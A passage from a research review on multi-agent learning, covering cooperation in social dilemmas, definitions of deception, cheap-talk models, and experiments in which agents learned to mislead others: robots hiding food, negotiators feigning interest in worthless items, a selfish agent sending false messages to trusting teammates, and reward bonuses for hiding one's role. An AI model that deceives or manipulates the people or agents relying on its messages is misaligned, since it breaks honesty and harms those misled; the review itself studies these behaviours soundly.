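The first column shows that self-interested agents still fail with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. But more sharing isn't always better. In Clean Up, agents earned almost twice as much at w = 0.5 as with complete sharing. When every agent benefits equally from every apple, each one struggles to learn which of its own actions helped, and an idle agent earns as much as a hard-working one. On the open Harvest map, a single defector can eat the last apples in a patch and ruin it for everyone, which may be why agents needed more sharing there.

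Most newer methods also change what the agents are trying to maximise. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), agents give part of their reward to partners whose actions seem to have helped them, and nothing to those whose actions seem harmful. According to the paper's analysis, two such agents cooperate more than half the time, but not always, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

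Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* by having agents report rewards to one another and adjust their own to match. If one agent repeatedly exploits another, the adjustment swaps their payoffs, T and S, so with the usual values the exploiter gets 0 and its victim 4. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does. Agents kept cooperating even when the researchers changed the scale of the rewards during training, whereas inequity aversion needed careful tuning. But the method relies on honest reports, and a false one could lead to an undeserved penalty.

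Inequity aversion and reward sharing both require agents to know what others earn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed this requirement. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward, then uses it to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's position. One test was Escape Room, where an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever, and each agent waiting at the door earns 10 if enough others pull. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever, while the best of the new agents did as well as agents that could see everybody's rewards. They also matched those agents in Clean Up, but did worse in Commons Harvest.

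The same study shows that a group can have a high total while dividing the work unfairly. In Clean Up, the most productive group collected about 1,530 apples, but its two poorest members did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Another group, whose inequity-averse agents estimated one another's rewards and future prospects, collected about 12 percent less but shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally. That arrangement collapsed when agents could see only part of the map, because their estimates of one another's prospects became misleading.

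### Choosing partners

Anastassacos and colleagues kept the usual prisoner's dilemma rewards but changed how agents met. Before each round, every agent in a group of Q-learners saw the others' most recent moves and chose a partner, who couldn't refuse. When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect every time.

Agents that could choose partners also defected at first, because they hadn't yet learned to choose well. After about 2,500 episodes, they were picking partners who had just cooperated and exploiting them. This gave cooperators more rounds and more chances to meet each other. From about 5,000 episodes, agents increasingly copied their partner's last move, which made exploitation less rewarding. By 15,000 episodes, most rounds ended in mutual cooperation and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy.

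An agent that defected to punish a defector looked like any other defector in the next round, so others were less likely to choose it. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most partway through training, although they relied on the tit-for-tat players to keep defectors in check. The group never reached cooperation when agents explored too little, and agents cooperated less often when they explored too much.

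This is better evidence than the work on inequity aversion that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate, because these agents gained nothing from anyone else's reward. But the environment made cooperation easier by showing them everyone's last move accurately, without any effort on their part. An agent couldn't hide a defection or falsely claim to have cooperated.

### Language models in the same games

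Recent language models bring far more general knowledge to these games but face some of the same difficulties. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules. Agents had to discover, for example, which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played five trials under the same rules. The agents couldn't communicate but could carry notes from one trial to the next.

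Almost every model did better in the second trial of the cleaning game than in the first. For several models, the improvement then faded, and most of the cleaning fell to fewer agents. In the harvesting game, every team eventually exhausted the apples, even though the strongest model discussed the dilemma in its notes. The study used only three sets of hidden rules per game, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

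Guo, Fang and colleagues also mixed five different models in one team. One cooperative agent kept the apples growing in the cleaning game, though it reduced its own return by doing so, but in the harvesting game one agent's cooperation couldn't stop the others from using up the apples.

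## What counts as deception by a learning agent, and when does it pay?

In most of the games described so far, agents could see what the others did. Deception becomes possible when one agent knows something that another doesn't, such as its own strength or its next move. Researchers disagree about which uses of that advantage count as deception, and many don't define the term. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, seven of which gave no formal definition.

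### Three definitions

Biologists use a definition of deception that doesn't depend on what an animal is thinking. Tufted capuchin monkeys give a "hiccup" call when they see a wild cat or a snake. Low-ranking monkeys also give it when dominant monkeys are keeping them away from food. Listeners sometimes run higher into the trees, and the caller gets the food. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) calls this functional deception, because the caller benefits when listeners respond as if there were a predator.

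Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, adapt this definition to AI systems. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. To separate deception from error, they look for signals that become more likely as their usefulness to the sender increases, that recur in similar situations, and that change what the receiver does. An agent that breaks a promise once because of a random exploratory move is not deceptive by this test.

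The information-theoretic definition starts from the channel that carries the message. Its capacity, the most information it can carry per second, is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

where W is the bandwidth, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, distinguish four kinds of deception:

- Degradation hides a signal in noise, either by weakening the signal, as camouflage does, or by adding noise.
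- Denial stops the victim from collecting information, as when a card player sits in front of a bright window so that opponents can't read their face.
- Corruption replaces a true message with a false one that looks like it.
- Subversion changes how the victim processes information, as political "spin" does.

Kopp and colleagues describe deception as an attempt to create a false belief, but their four categories are broader than the ordinary meaning of "deception". They include denial and added noise, which may only leave the victim uncertain, and often aware that somebody is interfering.

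Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed an intentional definition in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the proposition, and it is false.
- S does not believe the proposition.

"Believes" and "intentionally" have behavioural meanings here, so the definition can apply to a program. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. This is the case if the agent would no longer prefer the policy it chose were the outcome guaranteed anyway.

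Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target who sees this decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak signaller is retreating. Its payoffs when weak are therefore:

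| Weak signaller's choice | Target attacks | Target doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Retreat** | 1 | 3 |
| **Defend** | 0 | 2 |

In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, because the target holds back, and would get 1 by retreating. This bluff meets all three conditions. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, and would have attacked had it seen that the signaller was weak. The weak signaller defends to prevent an attack, since it would retreat and get 3 if the target were certain not to attack. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

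By that reasoning, it doesn't believe that it is weak either. The third condition therefore covers an agent whose behaviour ignores the truth as well as one that knows the truth and hides it. Some looseness of this kind is hard to avoid when we infer beliefs from behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts a similar approach, attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what the system will do.

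The definition is causal because it depends on what would happen if somebody changed one part of the game. Sahbane and colleagues represent the game as a graph, with arrows from each variable to those it affects. When they removed the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training, the signaller learned to retreat when weak, because it could no longer gain anything from bluffing. But the same method left an agent unable to learn anything in a second game, where its only way to earn points was to influence the other player, honestly or not.

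### Four test cases

The definitions agree about a successful bluff but differ on other cases.

| Case | Biological | Information-theoretic | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful bluff | Yes | Yes, corruption | Yes |
| Withheld fact | If the silence draws a mistaken response that benefits the sender | Yes, degradation | If the listener forms a false belief and the sender kept quiet to influence its decision |
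| Meaningless message | No | Only if it drowns out real information | No |
| Broken promise | If the partner's reliance on it benefits the sender | Yes, corruption | If the partner relied on it and the sender made it for that reason |

Suppose a seller doesn't mention a used car's worn brakes in order to get full price. A buyer who takes the silence to mean that the brakes are fine, and pays full price, is deceived under all three definitions. If the buyer instead suspects a problem and offers less, Kopp and colleagues' categories still apply because the seller hid information, but the buyer is only uncertain, with no false belief, and hasn't made the mistake the seller wanted.

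A sender who picks words at random deceives nobody if the listener ignores them. Burying one important document under thousands of irrelevant ones does reduce what the listener can learn, but under the intentional definition it counts as deception only if the listener ends up believing something false.

If a partner in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates only because it believes the sender's promise, the sender deceives it by defecting. A partner who always cooperates would have done so even if it had known the sender would defect. The sender exploits this partner, which gets 0 instead of 3, but the promise didn't cause its decision. The "lie rate" described earlier is therefore an upper limit on how often broken promises deceive anybody.

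### Why conflict of interest makes messages vague

A lie benefits its sender only if someone acts on it, so a sender's incentives depend on how listeners respond. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this problem in 1982. It covers cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked when they are sent. *Truthful AI Advisors*, by Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), sets out the most common version of the model.

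A sender sees the state ω, a random number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. It sends a message, and a receiver who can't see the state chooses an action a. Their payoffs are

receiver: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)²

The receiver wants the action to match the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by b, the sender's bias. Both players know b. The sender might be an adviser on commission who wants clients to invest somewhat more than is good for them.

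Precise messages can't stay credible under this conflict. With b = 0.1, a sender who sees 0.5 would report 0.6 to a trusting receiver. If the receiver expects this and subtracts 0.1, the sender reports 0.7, and so on. Vaguer messages can be credible because a sender with only a few messages to choose from can't exaggerate slightly.

Suppose that the sender says "low" when the state is below some value t and "high" when it is above. The receiver's best response is the middle of each range, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. At the boundary, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, so the action it wants, t + 0.1, has to be halfway between those responses:

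t + 0.1 = ½ [ t/2 + (1 + t)/2 ]

This gives t = 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who sees 0.25 wants an action of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "low" truthfully.

With more groups, the same condition at every boundary makes each group 4b longer than the one below it. N groups fit between 0 and 1 only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two groups and 1.2 with three, so at most two groups are possible. The table shows the most informative equilibrium at several levels of bias.

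| Sender's bias b | Most groups possible | Boundaries between groups | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

In the last row, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them and always chooses 0.5. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every lower level of bias, because the sender gains nothing from sending informative messages if the receiver ignores them.

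The sender loses from this too. At b = 0.1, its average loss is 0.093 when it babbles and 0.041 with two groups, but would be only 0.01 if the receiver always knew the state. The sender would do better if it could commit to telling the truth, but it can't do so through cheap talk.

A receiver who understands the sender's incentives isn't fooled on average. At b = 0.1, the receiver's action averages 0.5 over all states, which equals the average state, although the sender would like an average of 0.6. Conflict of interest therefore makes messages vague without giving the sender a systematic advantage.

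To gain such an advantage, the sender needs a listener with the wrong idea of how it behaves. In the formal model in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a listener updates its beliefs by the rule

new belief in a state ∝ old belief × estimated chance of this message in that state

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term can be wrong. Suppose that half of a seller's goods are bad and the seller calls everything good. A listener who thinks that the seller lies about only one bad item in ten will be 91 percent sure that an item is good, when the true figure is 50 percent. A naive listener may have started with that mistaken estimate. A slow listener may be relying on how the seller behaved in the past, and an inattentive one may never have checked.

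Being deceived isn't always worse than being told something vague. If the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model takes every number at face value, a sender with a bias of 0.1 exaggerates by 0.1 where it can. The receiver's average squared error is then about 0.009, less than a third of the error in the best equilibrium. With a bias of 0.4 the error would be 0.117, and the receiver would do better to ignore the message. (Language models given the sender's role mostly report the state plus their bias, Hasani Balyani and colleagues found.)

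### Rare lies, costs, punishment and reputation

Even a listener who isn't fooled on average can be fooled in particular cases. In the war game, the target knows that one defender in ten is bluffing, but it is still right not to attack, because attacking would be a mistake nine times out of ten. The bluff works because strong signallers are common. If more than half of the defenders were weak, the target would attack them and bluffing would no longer be worthwhile.

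Listeners can tolerate far more lies when ignoring a true message is dangerous. Suppose a monkey loses 1 unit of energy when it runs from an alarm and 100 when it ignores a real one. It should run whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 1 percent, even if nearly all alarms are false.

Capuchins discount some alarms. According to Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, the monkeys are less likely to flee from a hiccup alarm when competing for food, though they look around about as often as at other times. When the researchers played recordings of false alarms away from contested food, monkeys reacted as often as they did to real ones, so listeners seem to judge by the situation rather than the sound. But they may ignore all calls while competing for food, so the experiment doesn't show that they have learned to expect deception.

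What a signaller loses by sending a signal can also keep the signal honest. By defending, a weak signaller in the war game gives up 1 point to gain 2. If it had to give up more than 2 points, it would retreat, and the target could rely on what it saw. Strong signallers would lose nothing, since defending suits them anyway. The biologist Amotz Zahavi went further with his handicap principle, which holds that a signal must handicap its sender to be honest. The usual example is a peacock's tail. *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) cites an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when signalling meant a large loss and disappeared when the loss was small.

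Kopp and colleagues simulated an evolving population playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and added deceivers to it. Whether the deceivers could establish themselves also depended heavily on the payoff penalty for deceiving. Even when they were few and soon died out, they could cause a lasting shift in the population towards always defecting.

Punishment penalizes lying rather than signalling itself. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated 3,000 agents of three strengths who signalled how aggressive they were and could then fight. At the start, 85 percent signalled falsely. The winner of a fight took resources from the loser, and took more if the loser had lied. With default settings, the strongest agents took 75 percent of an honest loser's resources and all of a dishonest loser's.

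Severe penalties eventually eliminated deception, but it persisted under somewhat milder ones, at rates that differed between the three groups. The agents had no memory and no preference for being truthful themselves. They punished liars because doing so benefited them. Punishment is easy in this model, though, because a fight always reveals an agent's true strength.

Reputation can do the same work when players meet repeatedly. Suppose that the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model learns the true state after each round and trusts the sender until it catches a lie, after which both babble forever. At b = 0.1, a successful exaggeration gains the sender 0.01 once and costs it 0.083 in every later round. Honesty is therefore the better choice when

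γ ≥ 0.01/(0.01 + 0.083) ≈ 0.11

This is the grim-trigger calculation from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but with a threshold much lower than the 1/3 in that game. The calculation holds only if the receiver finds out the truth and recognises the sender the next time they meet. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learners gave up short-term gains to keep a good reputation.

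### Learners in signalling games

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested Q-learners in the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith designed to show how costly signals could be honest. One player, the beneficiary, may be thirsty and can send a costly signal that it needs water. The other, the donor, has water and decides whether to give it away. The donor survives for certain if it keeps the water and with probability U if it gives it up. A beneficiary without water dies if it is thirsty and survives with probability V if it isn't.

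Each agent's reward was its own survival plus r times the other's, where r measures how closely the two are related. The agents were therefore not strictly self-interested, and a donor that counted only its own survival would never give. The learners played 500 rounds in each of 1,000 runs. The table shows how often each learned the expected strategy, at the learning rate and discount factor that worked best.

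| r | U | V | Beneficiary never signals | Donor's expected strategy | Donor learns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83% | Always keep | 97% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 46% | Always give | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 82% | Always give | 48% |

The beneficiary's most common strategy was never to signal, whether or not the donor gave. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game offers no incentive for honest signalling. But they ran it with a beneficiary that was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so the donor could learn nothing from a signal. The result shows that learners tend to drop a signal that lowers their payoff without changing what the donor gives them, but it is weak evidence about honesty when one player has private information.

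In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two reinforcement learners play Crawford and Sobel's game, in which only the sender knows the state. The state had six possible values, and the learners had no memory of earlier rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each level of bias, the gap between the sender's and receiver's preferences. The pairs almost always settled on an equilibrium, and messages became less informative as the bias rose, as the theory predicts.

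The learners babbled only when babbling was the only equilibrium. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. At smaller biases, they often fell short of the most informative one. Neighbouring states were 0.2 apart, so a sender with a bias below 0.1 would rather tell the truth than claim the next state up. Yet the pairs communicated perfectly only when the bias was almost zero. More exploration brought them closer to the most informative equilibrium.

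In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) explain how learning can end babbling. They paired a Q-learning sender with a receiver who knows the sender's current policy and always plays the best response to it. Suppose the sender's messages are meaningless, but by chance it starts using one slightly more often when the state is high. The receiver then answers that message with a slightly higher action. This raises the sender's reward for the message in high states and lowers it in low ones, so the sender shifts its use of the message from low states to high ones, and the message gradually acquires a meaning.

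When the sender and receiver had the same interests, agents in simulations with 21 states achieved at least 98 percent of the possible benefit from communication, even if they started from babbling. But they never reached 100 percent, even if they started from complete honesty. The sender sometimes sends a random message to explore, so the receiver discounts every message and keeps its action closer to 0.5. The sender then learns to exaggerate to compensate, even though it gains nothing from misleading the receiver.

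Calvano and colleagues proved that when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, the sender never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria once the bias exceeds a small threshold (0.025 with 21 states). In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message for all of the highest states, while its messages for lower states kept changing. In each lower state, it learned to use the message it had been using for a slightly higher one. As that message lost value, the sender switched to another for the higher state. The message for the lowest state eventually fell out of use, lost its meaning, and became available for a state nearer the middle.

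The sender is always learning to exaggerate, but this receiver adjusts its interpretation at once, so it isn't misled. At any moment, the sender still sends distinct messages for most of the lower states. Both players therefore earned more on average than in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan's pairs did settle, possibly because their receiver also learned by trial and error and couldn't respond to each change immediately.

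These results mostly support the view that a sender can't systematically fool a receiver that adapts. Condorelli and Furlan found one exception. When they made low states more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse, and the sender better, than if the receiver had ignored every message. They have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver had several equally good responses to some messages and learned the ones that suited the sender.

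Calvano and colleagues haven't tested a receiver that learns more slowly than the sender, but they expect that messages would become less informative. The sender would keep exaggerating to influence a response that had already changed. They think communication might then collapse into babbling.

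## In which experiments did trained agents learn to mislead one another?

In theory, a sender benefits from misleading messages mainly when the listener has the wrong idea of how the sender behaves. Between 2007 and 2023, several research groups built agents, none of them large language models, that could gain by misleading one another. Some learned to mislead, while others never learned to communicate and so could not lie.

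### Robots competing for food

The earliest of these experiments used evolution rather than reinforcement learning. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated robots searching a three-metre square arena for "food", an object that gave off red light. A "poison" object gave off the same light, and robots could tell the two apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost them for time at the poison. They could also switch on a blue light, without penalty, that other robots could see.

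A small neural network controlled each robot, and the robot's genome fixed the network's 30 connection weights for life. The researchers combined and mutated the genomes of successful robots to produce each new generation. Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots and evolved for 500 generations. The first genomes were random, so the blue light had no meaning at the start.

Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others to the food made feeding harder for itself. Floreano and colleagues varied this conflict of interest by forming colonies of either identical or unrelated robots and selecting either the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

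In three of the combinations, useful signals evolved, and colonies did better than control colonies whose blue lights didn't work. When the robots were identical and selection favoured the best colonies, they lit up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in eight. Other robots nearly always approached the light in the first case and avoided it in the second.

When the robots were unrelated and selection favoured the best individuals, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs. These colonies did worse than the controls, but in 17 of the runs the robots still tended to approach blue light.

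Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots' attraction to blue light evolved before the false signals did. Early on, robots lit up at random, but because they gathered at the food, most of the blue light was there, and approaching it led other robots to food. Robots could then exploit this attraction by lighting up elsewhere. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if robots were slowly adapting to the false signals.

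Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested the first part of this explanation. They used unrelated, individually selected robots and forced them to light up at random half the time. Within a few generations, blue light was brighter near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9 the light consistently attracted the robots.

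When Mitri and colleagues also let the robots' use of their lights evolve, the robots began to conceal where the food was. The information the lights gave about its location peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 percent did so more than half the time.

The light always remained somewhat informative. As it became a poorer guide to food, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up while feeding attracted fewer competitors. Selection against lighting up near food became too weak to remove every mutation that caused it. Mitri and colleagues then cut the mutation rate a hundredfold. Robots lit up near the food 8 percent of the time instead of 12 percent, but the light was just as informative, because more robots were now at the food.

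Hiding food may leave other robots less informed without misleading them. In the 2009 experiment, the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light to the end, which suggests that following it still helped them a little.

### Negotiators with and without a shared language

In a negotiation, both sides gain from a deal, but each wants the better share. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used a game in which two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. The full set is worth 10 points to each player, but the value of each item to a player is private. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

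The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then trained a copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its own score in negotiations with the original network. They kept the original fixed because the messages drifted away from human language when both networks learned. The strongest version also drafted ten possible messages at each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score.

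| Negotiator | Score against imitation network (own, partner's) | Score against people (own, partner's) | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3, 4.2 | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which their negotiators feigned interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a supposed concession. In their example, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the negotiator, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It first asked for the hats and books, offering only the ball. When its human partner refused, it gave up the books and asked for only the hats. The partner accepted, and the negotiator scored 10 points to the partner's 6.

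This is weak evidence of deception. Lewis and colleagues don't say how often it happened or whether the network that only imitated people did it too. Asking for nearly everything is also an ordinary opening bid, and the partner might have accepted the final deal anyway. A better test would be whether the negotiator stopped asking for items it didn't value once its partner could see its values.

The negotiators more clearly learned tactics suited to a partner that couldn't adapt. They often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked better on the imitation network than on people, who sometimes preferred no deal to giving in. They also opened some messages with words of agreement, then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the negotiators had picked up a pattern in the human data, where such words usually came near the end of a negotiation and the other side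 rarely bargained further.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, used a similar game but trained two agents together from scratch, without human language. The agents could exchange non-binding messages made of arbitrary symbols and make binding proposals for dividing the items. In some versions, the partner couldn't see the proposals and had to accept or reject them based only on the symbols.

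Self-interested agents gained nothing from the symbols. Together they earned 75 percent of the highest possible joint reward when they could exchange only symbols and 77 percent when they couldn't communicate. When they could also see each other's proposals, they earned 87 percent. Agents rewarded for their combined score learned to use the symbols, earning 99 percent with them and 95 percent without any communication.

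The selfish agents' messages were mostly one repeated symbol. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the agents' private values from the messages. It guessed the second agent's values in each pair correctly 25 percent of the time when the agents were selfish and 81 percent when they shared their rewards, compared with 20 percent for a program that saw no messages.

The selfish agents' messages had no meaning, so the agents didn't deceive each other with them. Cao and colleagues think the messages were meaningless partly because the agents couldn't remember earlier negotiations and so couldn't punish a partner for unreliable messages.

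Self-interest alone can't explain why Cao and colleagues' agents differed from Lewis and colleagues' agents, since both sets of agents were selfish. One likely reason is that the imitation network in Lewis and colleagues' experiment already attached meanings to words, and those meanings stayed fixed while the other agent learned to exploit them. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, both agents began with meaningless symbols and kept learning. The studies also used different networks and training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

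Selfish agents could still exploit more generous partners. Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent in a group that included partners with shared rewards. With only the symbol channel open, it earned 97 to 100 percent of its highest possible reward against those partners, even though the symbols carried no information.

Self-interested agents also failed to use messages in Cleanup and Harvest, the games described earlier in which agents clear a river or share a stock of apples. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), every agent sent a symbol at each step, and the others received it one step later. When agents learned what to send from their own game reward, the symbols had almost no relation to what listeners did next.

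Jaques and colleagues then paid agents for influencing one another. The bonus measured how far a message shifted a listener's action probabilities from what they would have been without it. For example, if a listener would normally go to the river half the time but goes 90 percent of the time after a certain symbol, the sender's bonus is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Messages now reflected what their senders were doing, and the groups earned more. Agents that were more open to influence also tended to earn more themselves (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). The bonus didn't require messages to be true, but listeners learned only from their own game reward and could ignore messages that didn't help them.

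Jaques and colleagues argue that lying wouldn't have benefited the agents, because they met repeatedly and a liar would have lost its influence, but they didn't test this directly. In Cleanup, agents did best when they learned what to send from the influence bonus alone, without any game reward. Those senders had no reason to lie for extra apples, so their honesty doesn't show how a sender that could gain from lying would behave.

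### One selfish agent in a trusting team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide much stronger evidence of deception. They trained a team of agents to cooperate by exchanging messages, then replaced one member with a self-interested agent. They used three tasks, all on a grid:

- **Coverage:** six agents explore a map full of obstacles. An agent earns 1 point for entering a cell that no agent has visited.
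- **Split coverage:** the agents start in the left half of the map, but only new cells in the right half earn points.
- **Path planning:** 16 agents travel to separate goals in a crowded warehouse where two agents can't occupy the same cell. An agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at its goal.

Each agent saw only its surroundings. Its neural network turned what it saw into a list of numbers, which the agent sent to those nearby. They combined it with other messages and passed the result on. In the coverage tasks, for example, agents could use these messages to avoid cells that others had already visited. During the team's training, each agent learned from its teammates' rewards as well as its own, so it had a reason to send useful messages.

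Blumenkamp and Prorok then froze the team's policies while the selfish agent learned from its own reward alone. They compared its results with and without the ability to send messages. Finally, they let the team resume training with the selfish agent present. The table shows the average reward per agent.

| Task | Agent | No messages from selfish agent | Messages from selfish agent | After team retrains |
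|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Selfish | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | Teammates | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Selfish | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | Teammates | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | Selfish | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | Teammates | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Sending messages raised the selfish agent's reward by 128 percent in coverage, 229 percent in split coverage and 112 percent in path planning. Without messages, it earned less than its average teammate in every task, so its advantage came from what it told the others.

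The frozen teammates had learned to rely on messages when everyone's messages were useful, and they couldn't learn from being misled. Once its teammates could retrain, the selfish agent lost its advantage and earned less on average than it had without sending messages, while they recovered most of what they had lost. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work. A selfish agent that could also adapt might find new ways to mislead the team.

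In another test, a wall divided the map, with the selfish agent on one side and its teammates on the other. They could still exchange messages across the wall, but they no longer competed for the same cells. The selfish agent learned to cover its own half and earned about the same with or without messages. Its teammates' rewards didn't fall. So deceptive messages appeared only when the agents competed for cells.

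### How a decoder exposed the false messages

The messages were lists of numbers, so nobody could tell by reading them whether they were true. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate neural network, a decoder, to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observations from its messages. After training on 50,000 examples from cooperative agents, the decoder could translate messages it hadn't seen before.

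The reconstructions were accurate for cooperative agents but false for the selfish agent. In the coverage tasks, the decoded map didn't match the cells the agent had visited, and in path planning, the decoded goal wasn't the agent's real one.

The frozen teammates still interpreted messages in the code they had learned together, so a message that was false in that code could mislead them, even if a mismatch meant only that the selfish agent had developed its own code. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a decoder to read the teammates' internal estimates of which cells the whole group had visited. Those estimates became inaccurate when the selfish agent sent messages. The messages therefore gave the teammates something like a false belief, and the sender benefited.

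The selfish agent had an unusual advantage in learning to do this. An ordinary policy-gradient learner adjusts only the probabilities of its own actions. Blumenkamp and Prorok used a sum over every agent j:

Σ<sub>j</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>j</sub>(a<sub>j</sub> | z) × A

Here θ stands for the selfish agent's network weights, π<sub>j</sub>(a<sub>j</sub> | z) is the probability of the action that agent j took given all the agents' observations z, and A is how much better than expected the selfish agent did. The terms for its teammates measure how a small change in θ would have changed the probability of each teammate's action by changing the selfish agent's messages.

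If slightly raising one number in a message would make a teammate more likely to turn left, and the selfish agent earned more than expected when the teammate turned left, the update raises that number. Without information about how its messages affect the teammate's actions, the selfish agent would have to try different messages and infer their effects from its own reward, which also depends on other events.

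The calculation requires access to the teammates' networks. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that agents exchanging continuous numbers in this way are effectively parts of one large network. With discrete symbols, an agent usually has to learn from reward alone. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent was neither instructed to deceive nor rewarded for it, but its success doesn't show that an agent without such access would find the same messages. The evolving robots developed false signals without it, though their signals were far simpler.

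### Hidden roles

In games such as Werewolf and Among Us, players must cooperate without knowing who is on their side. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser built such a game, Rescue the General, for *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022). In its main version, four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find and kill the general, while one green player earns points by harvesting trees. Only the red player can see which team others belong to. Players can't send messages, so they reveal or hide their roles through their actions.

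Aitchison and colleagues gave some red agents an extra reward for making others less likely to guess their role. Suppose an observer currently gives role z a probability of P(z), and a player with that role would take action a with probability π<sub>z</sub>(a). After seeing the action, the observer should multiply its belief in the player's true role by

ρ = π<sub>true</sub>(a) / Σ<sub>z</sub> π<sub>z</sub>(a)P(z)

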